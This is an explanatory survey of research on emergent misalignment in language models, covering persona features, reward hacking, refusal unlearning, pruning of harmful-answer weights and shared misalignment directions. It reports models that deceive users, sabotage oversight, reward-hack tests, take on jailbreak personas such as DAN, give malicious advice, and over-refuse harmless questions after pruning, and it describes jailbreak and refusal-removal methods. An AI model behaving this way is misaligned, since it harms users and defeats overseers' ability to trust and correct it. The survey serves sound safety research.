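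Researchers used a small amount of training to realign a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After about 120 examples of secure code, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. A similar amount of good health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5 percent, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and on a wider set of tests some bad behavior remained slightly above its original level. Researchers disagree about how far such retraining undoes the change.

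In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers misaligned. The fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, a higher rate than fine-tuning produced in any of the four models.

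Vetter and colleagues also tested whether strengthening any heavily changed feature would cause misalignment. In the three models they tested, strengthening 50 random features from the pool of heavily changed ones produced misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the features they had picked by hand from the same pool. The difference is clear, but the averages for the hand-picked features are low because only a fifth of them caused any misalignment. People and language models name the features after reading examples of the text that activates them, so a name like "jailbreak persona" is an interpretation, and it predicts what the feature does only some of the time.

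The change to the weights can be tiny. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Turner, Soligo and others (2025), who reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single table of weights. Such an adapter changes the table's output from *Wx* to

*Wx + b(a · x)*

where *x* is the input and *a* and *b* are two lists of learned numbers. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, that comes to 8,192 new numbers. Whatever the input, the adapter can only push the output forward or backward along the single arrow *b*. This fits the idea that the model already contained the hostile character, because so few numbers could hardly hold a new one.

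In the same work, models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time while 99 percent of their answers stayed coherent, so the fine-tuning had not simply broken them. But coherence is a much lower standard than competence. A recommendation to hire a hitman is coherent but would be of little use to anyone, and these tests don't show how well a hostile model could carry out a plan.

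### Rewards for wrong answers and for cheating

The models in all of these experiments imitated written examples, which might have carried traces of the hostile or careless instructions used to produce them. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader gave high rewards for insecure code or for inaccurate advice on health, law or cars, and the model became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so most of the content of the hostile behavior had to come from the model.

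The original o3-mini often referred to itself as ChatGPT in its written reasoning. After training on the bad rewards, it sometimes referred instead to a "bad boy" persona, or to AntiGPT and DAN, two characters from popular jailbreaks. This suggests that the training may have selected a different character, though a model's written reasoning need not be what determines its answer.

Developers rarely reward wrong answers on purpose, but they often do so by accident. A coding model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. This is closer to the remaining sense of harm, since the model is rewarded while the user gets a program that doesn't work. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0 percent on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived users more often, was more likely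 to sabotage oversight, and had a more active toxic persona feature. Vetter and colleagues list work by MacDiarmid and others (2025) among several studies in which misspecified or seemingly harmless rewards did lead to emergent misalignment.

The teaching comparison suggests a remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting. A developer who expects some bad behavior during training adds an instruction requesting or permitting it. If the model is allowed to pass the tests by any means, cheating is no longer a sign of dishonesty, and the Assistant's character should change less. According to Anthropic, Tan and others (2025) showed that such prompts can prevent emergent misalignment, and Azarbal and others (2025) used them during reinforcement learning to reduce reward hacking.

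The remedy has practical limits. Anthropic found that the prompts that elicit a behavior most strongly tend to protect best against learning it, but the relationship is noisy, so it can be hard to choose a good prompt in advance. In some cases, longer training weakened the protection. The developer also has to guess beforehand which bad behavior the training will produce.

### Unlearning refusals in one subject

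Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, report a broad effect from another kind of narrow training. They wanted models to stop refusing requests in one subject, without showing them any harmful answers. They collected the models' own refusals and trained against them with the loss

*L = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])*

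Here *y* is a refusal, *π* is the model in training, *π₀* is the original model, *β* is a constant, and *σ* maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks toward zero as the refusal becomes less likely than it was in the original model.

The table shows how often two models refused before and after this training on requests about safety, one of the researchers' seven subjects.

| Subject of the request | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Qwen-7B before | Qwen-7B after |
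|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94% | 36.6% | 98% | 18.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 93% | 13% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 71% |
| Harmless requests | 42% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 10.5% |

Refusals fell in other subjects too, most of all in cybersecurity, while scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by about one point or less. Unlearning refusals about cybersecurity had much less effect on other subjects, reducing Mistral's refusals of safety requests from 94 to 64 percent and hardly changing its refusals about bias. Adding examples of proper refusals from the other subjects to the training reversed only part of the loss. Mistral's refusals in cybersecurity recovered fully, but those about bias rose only to 56.5 percent.

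Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals, so their results concern harmful compliance. The training may have weakened a refusal mechanism shared by all subjects, which would explain the results at least as well as the idea that the training selected a more permissive character. Before the training, the researchers had compared Mistral's internal patterns for the seven subjects. The pattern for safety overlapped with all the others, and the pattern for cybersecurity overlapped mostly with the one for safety. These overlaps roughly matched where refusals later declined. Qwen also became much less likely to refuse harmless requests, as one would expect if the training had weakened a shared mechanism.

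### Does "character" explain anything?

The main objection to the persona view is that it can explain any result after the fact. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues imagined that emergent misalignment had never happened. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so a defender of the view could have said that the model had predictably taken on the character of a clumsy but decent programmer. If the view fits both outcomes, "character" may be only a name for whatever pattern turns up.

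One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, because the answers insert a vulnerability for no apparent reason. The reader disagreed, saying that programmers open up file permissions just to make an error message go away, and that bad engineers far outnumber competent saboteurs. The author answered that the model fills in only a few missing lines of a program, and that those lines always contain a vulnerability. The account also requires only that malice become more likely than it was before the training, not that it become likely overall.

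The table with the saboteur shows what they disagree about. The examples favor the saboteur because a careless programmer leaves a security hole only 30 percent of the time. If that figure were 90 percent, the same as the saboteur's, no number of examples would favor one over the other. Nobody had measured these probabilities before the experiment, so the reader is right that hostility after training on insecure code was, by itself, a weak test of the account.

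The teaching comparison is a much better test. Whatever the exact probabilities, a security hole is weaker evidence about its author's character if the user asked for it, so the persona view predicts less misalignment in that case. The opposite result would have been hard to reconcile with that view. Betley and colleagues had published the comparison a year before the post appeared, so the post did not predict the result in advance. But the idea that language models simulate characters goes back to at least 2022, and other researchers have since used inoculation prompting to produce the same effect deliberately.

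Measurements inside the model also support the account. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature had already risen when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although their behavioral test showed misalignment only at a larger share. Marks and colleagues also cite a result that we would not expect from a simple gate. Tice and others (2026) changed the stock of characters itself by adding more descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining text. Descriptions of badly behaved systems made the finished assistant behave worse, and descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

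The account is much worse at predicting how large an effect will be. If training followed Bayes' rule literally, 6,000 examples would make the saboteur almost certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20 percent of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the literal reading too strong. So a developer can't use the account to work out how much bad data is safe. Wang and colleagues had to test this by experiment. They found that 25 percent bad data was enough to cause misalignment with health advice, while with code it took 75 percent.

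Some results are also hard to explain with the persona view. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. A defender can say that a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, while a harmful answer in a chat is evidence about the Assistant. That seems partly right, but Vetter and colleagues think the phrasing of machine-written text may also matter, and the persona view gives no particular reason to expect that. They also cite a study in which training on purely aesthetic preferences led to emergent misalignment. One can think of a character to fit that result too, which was the skeptical reader's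 complaint.

There is also some evidence that fine-tuning does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a harmless dice problem or with poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's text, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It continued with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88 percent of the time and with the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Over many variants of this test, the pretrained version gave both outcomes roughly equal probability. Perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes, or perhaps the model has acquired preferences that don't belong to any character. In the latter case, even perfect knowledge of the Assistant's character might not be enough for a developer to predict what the model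 will do.

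## The view that harmful answers depend on parts of their own

Steady benchmark scores after tampering don't show whether a model writes harmful and ordinary answers with the same weights. Orgad and colleagues tried to find out by removing weights. If both kinds of answer depend on the same weights, removing the ones that produce malware should damage ordinary answers about as much. If the model loses the ability to write malware but still gives good ordinary answers, some of its weights matter mainly for harmful ones.

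### Choosing which weights to remove

The technique is called pruning. Researchers set selected weights to zero and see what the model can no longer do. To select them, Orgad and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers, so they disabled refusal in each model and collected its own answers to 412 harmful requests. For an answer *y* to a request *x*, they computed the loss

*L = −log P(y | x)*

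which is low when the model considers the answer likely. The gradient ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss changes as a single weight *w* increases. Each weight then gets the score

*s(w) = w · ∂L/∂w*

averaged over all the answers. Setting *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*s(w)*. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.02. Its score is −0.01, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the harmful answers slightly less likely. If the gradient were +0.02, the weight would be holding those answers back, and removing it would make them more likely. An earlier version of the method ignored the sign and treated both weights as equally important. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and targeted only weights that promote harmful answers.

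Some of those weights also matter for grammar or arithmetic. The researchers therefore scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign of the score, because a large effect in either direction is a reason to keep a weight. They kept the weights that scored highest on this second test and set the other targeted weights to zero.

The final set contained about 0.0005 percent of a model's weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 40,000, fewer than in a rank-16 LoRA correction to a single table of weights.

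### What the models lost

Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Chat models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests even without pruning, so they tested the pruned models with jailbreaks. The table gives harmfulness scores before and after pruning for three of the jailbreaks.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
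|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt, averaged over ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant complies | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The hardest test combined two attacks, removing the weights behind refusal and supplying the first words of a harmful answer. On requests from a separate test set, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, so the larger one still gave a good deal of harmful help. Pruning worked much better on requests from the collection the researchers had used to find the weights to prune, where it cut scores under the same attacks by more than 90 percent in all three models.

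The pruned models often broke down when they failed to comply. One that had suggested poisons for someone's food now printed a single letter over and over. Orgad and colleagues present pruning as a way to study models, not as a safety measure ready for use.

Pruning an equal number of random weights of similar size changed neither harmfulness nor ordinary performance. Pruning the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the highest-scoring ones did. The effect therefore depended on which weights were pruned, and the weights' importance to harmful answers seems to decline gradually, with no sharp boundary around a harmful part.

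The researchers also tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, using answers to trivia questions, but they could not do it cleanly. As the models lost facts, they also lost the ability to write harmful answers, roughly in proportion. This counts against the idea that a clever enough search could cut any ability out of a network. It also shows that harmful answers depend on general abilities, as one would expect, since a model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry can't explain how to make a poison.

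Weights identified using one kind of harmful request also affected answers to other kinds. For example, Orgad and colleagues took requests about malware, removed any that overlapped with another category, and used the rest to choose which weights to prune. The model's answers about physical harm and hate speech then became less harmful too. If each kind of harm had its own weights, pruning for malware should not have changed the answers about hate speech.

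Ordinary performance fell slightly, with Llama's accuracy on trivia questions dropping from 68 to 64 percent and that of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 69 to 65. Standard benchmarks missed a larger side effect. When the researchers asked harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2 to 70 percent. The smaller Qwen model still answered nearly all of them but began apologizing first in 73 percent of cases.

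### Safety training helps create the separation

A model might acquire separate weights for harmful answers in pretraining because harmful text differs from other text. To check this, Orgad and colleagues pruned the published intermediate versions of Olmo 3. They measured how much of the model's harmfulness they could remove while lowering its trivia accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points.

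| Stage of Olmo 3 7B | Reduction when the attacker supplies the first words | Reduction when the attacker also removes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| After added mathematics and code | 55% | not tested |
| After long documents | 78% | not tested |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 82% | 39% |
| After preference optimization | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

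The last column shows that much of the early separation came from refusal, so the middle column alone overstates the early progress. After fine-tuning on examples, pruning mostly made the model refuse more often, and much of the harmfulness came back once the researchers disabled refusal. After preference optimization, pruning still reduced harmfulness with refusal disabled, which suggests that the model had come to rely on a small set of weights for writing harmful answers.

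Other models broadly fit this pattern. With the same limit on lost accuracy, pruning reduced harmfulness by 57 percent in the base version of Llama 8B and 95 percent in its chat version. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, harmfulness fell by 90 percent with refusal in place but only 40 percent without it. The base versions of Qwen are the exception, since their harmfulness fell by 95 percent or more. Before pruning, they refused or gave warnings in 40 to 48 percent of their answers, so their pretraining data probably contained examples of safe behavior.

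This comparison can't show which part of training causes the separation, because each Olmo version had more training than the one before it and the developers changed both the data and the method. Orgad and colleagues suspect that preference optimization is responsible, but say that confirming this would take a more controlled experiment. The separation also varies with model size. In Qwen models, they could not separate harmful from ordinary ability at 1.5 billion weights, and could do so at 7 billion only with a significant loss of ordinary ability. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

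So training produces at least some of the separation. A network that first uses largely the same weights for both kinds of answer can end up with some weights that matter mainly for one kind.

### Producing harm and understanding it

A security analyst can explain why a piece of malware is dangerous without being able to write it. Similarly, pruned models could explain why a request was harmful even though they had lost the ability to answer it. Orgad and colleagues asked them to judge whether a request was harmful and to explain why. At first the models refused almost every request for an explanation, although explaining a danger is harmless, so the researchers supplied the first words of a suitable answer.

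The 8-billion-weight Llama model then still recognized practically all harmful requests, and its explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model recognized 90 percent of harmful requests, and its explanations' score fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Both models kept most of their understanding, though Orgad and colleagues overstate this somewhat when they call it "intact". Llama also labeled 32 percent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 percent, which would cause a lot of trouble if it were used for moderation.

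Removing refusal instead made the models write harmful answers more readily, but it also made some of them worse at explaining harm. After the more aggressive of two removal methods, Qwen objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean software taken from pirate ships. It also recognized only 18 percent of harmful requests, down from 99 percent. This complicates the view that refusal is a removable layer, although the aggressive method removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the gentler one, which did less damage.

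Refusal was also easier to locate. Removing the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers reproduced the full effect. No equally short stretch of layers did the same for harmful answers. In Llama, the researchers needed half of the layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. The weights behind harmful answers are few, but they are scattered across much of the network and don't form a single unit that an engineer could remove.

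Pruned models also keep the knowledge needed for harmful answers. After fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples, they regained much of their ability to write such answers. In the examples that Orgad and colleagues print, the harmfulness scores of pruned and unpruned models are often close, but the pruned models' answers are less useful. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama model wrote a specification with a list of features, while the pruned one only named the tool and described it in a sentence. Its answer scored 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the unpruned model's. The difference was bigger when a language model rated how much each answer would help a malicious person, but it still rated some of the pruned models' answers as useful.

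With so few examples, the fine-tuning must have found another way to use what the model still knew.

### Pruning before harmful fine-tuning

Besides studying harmful compliance, Orgad and colleagues ask whether shared weights could explain emergent misalignment. If one small set of weights supports many kinds of harmful answer, fine-tuning that strengthens those weights for one subject should also strengthen them for the others.

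The researchers used 6,000 examples each of bad medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one subject and had it answer the questions from the other 1,000. From these answers they calculated which weights promoted the bad advice. Then they removed those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

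The pruned models gave far fewer malicious answers outside the subject of their training. For example, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, an unpruned Qwen model told a user who was fed up with her husband to steal from him. The pruned version suggested couples therapy. Pruning random weights had no such effect.

Pruning limited how far the behavior spread, but it did not stop the models from learning the bad advice. When the researchers tested the pruned models on the same questions they had used to find the weights, the models gave bad advice in the trained subject about as strongly as the unpruned ones.

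This result needs some care because the researchers chose the pruning settings that most reduced emergent misalignment when the weights and the fine-tuning data came from the same subject. A better test is whether pruning weights found with one subject also reduces misalignment when the model is fine-tuned on another. In most cases the reduction was about as large, which is good evidence that the subjects share something.

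This shared part is less clearly a mechanism for harm in general. Pruning the weights behind harmful compliance reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Orgad and colleagues conclude that harmful compliance and emergent misalignment are probably distinct, as Betley and colleagues had found from the models' behavior. The same mechanism may underlie malware and hate speech, or medicine and finance, but it does not seem to cover both obeying a harmful request and offering harm unasked. The experiments did not test agents that harm people for their own gain.

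The pruned models also learned to give bad advice without the weights that had produced it the first time, so those weights are not essential for it. Changing them may just be the easiest way for fine-tuning to produce bad advice, and it also changes the model's behavior everywhere. That would fit the persona view if changing the Assistant's general character is easier than learning a narrow habit. Orgad and colleagues think the weights they pruned may provide a structural basis for the persona features that OpenAI found in activations, but they did not measure whether pruning weakens those features.

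### Searches that found no clean separation

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) concluded nearly the opposite in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its chat version and found the directions in which training had changed each table of weights most. Some proposed defenses assume that these directions encode safety, so a developer can use them to filter later fine-tuning and block only the harmful part.

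To test the assumption, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. Both the mathematical and the harmful training were more effective along these directions than along random ones. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

The researchers also trained models on a mixture with 20 percent harmful data and tried to filter out the harm, but skill and harmfulness rose together. A partial version of the update raised Qwen-2.5 3B's score on mathematics problems from 61 to 65 percent and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 5. The full update raised them to 73 percent and 1.99.

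In the chat models, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematical training. If safety had its own region, harmful fine-tuning should have overlapped most with safety training, which it undoes. Two sets of harmful prompts also did not always produce activations more similar to each other than to those from harmless prompts.

These results conflict less with Orgad and colleagues' than they first appear to. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for broad directions, each combining a great many weights, and such a search could miss a few thousand scattered weights. They also studied what fine-tuning changes, while pruning tests what a model relies on when it answers. Their models had between 1 and 7 billion weights, a range in which Orgad and colleagues found little separation in the Qwen family. Still, a developer who wants to filter harm out of fine-tuning can't assume that the harmful part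 of an update lies along a separate direction.

The weights that a search identifies can also depend on the examples it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding the weights behind safe behavior, mainly refusal. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of weights found in all ten runs by the number found in at least one. If a method found the same weights every time, this ratio would be 1. For two methods that score individual weights, including the one that Orgad and colleagues adapted, it was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 after the researchers excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

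Those figures are low for anyone hoping to make a model safe by freezing the right weights. They are still far above chance, because ten unrelated selections of 1% of the weights would share almost none. These weights are also the ones behind refusal, so the instability may not carry over to the weights behind harmful answers.

### What shared machinery can still mean

Pruning shows that a model needs certain weights to write harmful answers in its usual way. It doesn't show that those weights are sufficient, or even that they represent harm. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) shows how misleading such evidence can be. Researchers removed the transistors of a microprocessor one at a time and checked which video games still ran. Some removals stopped only one game, because the transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that one game happened to need and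 another did not. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the chip has a transistor specifically for Donkey Kong.

Defenders of shared machinery can likewise argue that the pruned weights may do something general that harmful answers need more than trivia questions do. The refusals of harmless financial questions support this, because they suggest that the weights are related to subjects that models learn to treat cautiously, whether or not the request is harmful. But the chip analogy is limited, because weights found using malware also mattered for hate speech. Whatever these weights do is therefore common to quite different harmful answers and much less important for ordinary ones.

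Damage can also make a system look more divided than it is. Psychologists have often inferred separate mental systems from double dissociations, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. Some took a double dissociation between the past tenses of regular and irregular verbs as evidence that the brain handles rules and memorized words separately. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, neural network models offer another explanation, in which a single integrated system handles both kinds of verb. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusing and writing harmful answers, which a single system might also explain.

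Defenders can also point out that the search is designed to exclude weights that matter much for ordinary tasks, so it can't measure how much those shared weights contribute to a harmful answer. They probably contribute most of what is needed. A pruned model keeps its grammar, its facts and most of its ability to recognize danger, and 30 examples are enough to make it use them for harmful answers again.

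Even by Orgad and colleagues' own account, helpful models have the special weights too. These weights are most clearly separate from the rest in models with full safety training, which normally refuse harmful requests. Finding them in a model is therefore weak evidence of whether it will cause harm.

But defenders have to give up the strict version of their claim, that a finished model writes harmful and helpful answers with exactly the same parts. They also can't argue from it that reducing a model's ability to harm must reduce its ability to help by the same amount. In Qwen 14B, removing a few weights in every million took away most of the model's ability to harm and little of its ability to help, at least until someone fine-tuned the model again.

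## Whether one internal change explains the harm, and whether it can be undone

When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that promoted bad advice in one subject, fine-tuning on bad advice in another subject usually caused less emergent misalignment too. Bad medical advice and bad financial advice therefore seem to change something in common. The shared change could be general, such as a new character or a reversed objective. But both datasets consist of people asking for advice and getting bad answers, so it could also be a tendency to give bad answers mainly to similar questions.

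If fine-tuning changes one objective or one character, models made harmful by different training should be similar internally, misbehave in the same ways and recover with the same treatment. If the models have only learned from particular examples, their internal changes, their misbehavior and the treatment that works should depend on those examples.

### Similar directions in models trained on bad advice

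The best-known evidence for one change comes from Soligo, Turner and others (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. For each misaligned model, they computed

*v = (average activations on misaligned answers) − (average activations on aligned answers)*

which is the same kind of subtraction that produced the refusal direction. As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical. A direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in another.

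Similar activations could still come from different computations, so *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) examines attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations toward the misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads for each fine-tuned model by the size of this shift, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Three random lists of five would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries.

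Haseeb and Tahir also replaced the outputs of the fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs while the fine-tuned model was writing. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
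| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, though the test used only nine prompts. All three versions started from the same model, whose heads already had particular functions, and all three learned from bad advice, so some overlap would be likely even if each had only learned from its own examples.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared pattern before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-weight Qwen model twice, first with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and then with one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. From these differences, Nadaf kept four directions for each of four subjects, including code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions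 for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, without any harmful fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

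This is the strongest case so far that one change explains the harm, but with the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the bad behavior in the subject it was trained on. The intervention may have prevented this narrow learning, leaving nothing to spread. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, about two thirds of the misalignment remained. The rest of the harm may reach the model's answers by other routes, or removal may work less well after fine-tuning.

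*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that other internal changes can also cause the harm. Its method penalizes changes in a chosen set of internal features during fine-tuning. This suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the harmful behavior gradually returned with longer training, even when the penalty was strong.

Nadaf's experiments also weaken the best evidence for the persona view, the comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. The first training step on the insecure version pushed the model further toward misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version. But after 375 steps, between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned with the insecure version, and between 4.5 and 8.0 percent with the teaching version. In this model, the difference in implied intent did not produce the expected difference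 in behavior.

### Code and advice

Li and colleagues suspected that the directions in Soligo and others' work were similar because the datasets were similar. They computed misalignment directions for models trained on more varied data, including insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets in a different format. For example, a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a request for a function that takes the routine as an input and returns the same bad advice.

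| Starting model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

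The direction for bad medical advice is closer to the one for a taste for recorder solos than to the one for the same bad advice rewritten as code. Because the direction nearly vanishes when the format changes, it probably captures a good deal about ordinary conversation as well as misalignment. That would make the 0.80 weaker evidence for a single change that even harmless oddities set off.

Removing a direction taken from a different model can increase misalignment. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 percent, while removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model increased it to 15.3 percent. If both datasets had caused the same internal change, removing either direction should have helped.

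This doesn't contradict Nadaf's finding that code and advice share a pattern, because Nadaf measured how one model represents a reckless speaker when a prompt describes one. A model can have a common representation of recklessness even if some harmful datasets change its behavior in other ways.

Format also affects how much harm the training causes. When Li and colleagues changed only the format of their datasets, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average.

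They then asked whether one could predict which questions would get harmful answers. They took 822 real user prompts that leave room for a harmful reply and measured, in the model before harmful fine-tuning,

*distance = 1 − cos(h, m)*

where *h* is the model's activations at the end of a prompt, *m* is the average for the training prompts, and cos is their cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, answers to prompts closer to the training data were more harmful. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, while for the original models it was only −0.07.

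That figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual questions, and reported the layer that gave the best result for each model. For the advice datasets, distance was also related to how open-ended a prompt was. A question about what to do with one's savings leaves more room for harm than a request for a translation. For insecure code, though, open-endedness did not explain the pattern.

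Li and colleagues argue that their results rebut the idea that the model acquires an evil persona. When they instead told models to be evil in a prompt, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, so the harm did not depend on closeness to any training data. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across individual models. The comparison is evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, but not against the context-dependent mixture of characters that Marks and colleagues allow for.

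### What the model learns from the examples

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of a request from its task by building 12 datasets that paired medicine, finance and sports with giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine, for example, was likely to tutor badly in finance but less likely to write a harmful critique. Misalignment did spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. If training had changed the model's character in general, it is not obvious why misalignment would spread less easily to a new task.

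Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps doesn't seem to teach a model the narrow harmful behavior without also making it broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several such schedules while fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice. In general, the better a model had learned the harmful data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. When one run had learned the data at least as well as another, it was less misaligned by at most about 4 points on a 100-point scale, on sets of 200 or more questions. More drastic changes to the training might still avoid broad misalignment.

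A model's activations before harmful fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions later became. So the starting model partly determines which questions get more harmful answers. It cannot be the only influence, because different harmful datasets affected the questions differently.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones also did, to a lesser degree. The persona view has trouble explaining the second result, since writing popular chemistry answers does not suggest a malicious character. Forgetting some of the earlier safety training may explain part of the effect.

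Even if no character is involved, something must connect training on insecure code to advice about robbing banks. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the changes that training on different texts would make to a model's weights. Using models already misaligned by insecure code, they calculated the change from each code example and from each of the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions. For a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one's change was more like those from the harmful answers 87 percent of the time in a Mistral model and 60 percent in a Qwen model, compared with 50 percent by chance. Learning to write insecure code therefore changes the weights in partly the same way as learning to give those harmful answers would. This overlap might come from a character with both habits, or from any other computation that the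 two kinds of text share.

### Eight behaviors instead of one score

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a few open questions and count the misaligned answers. Two models could get the same score even if one lies and the other insults people, so the score can't show whether they misbehave alike. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviors separately: abuse, hostility toward humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false factual claims and sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 versions.

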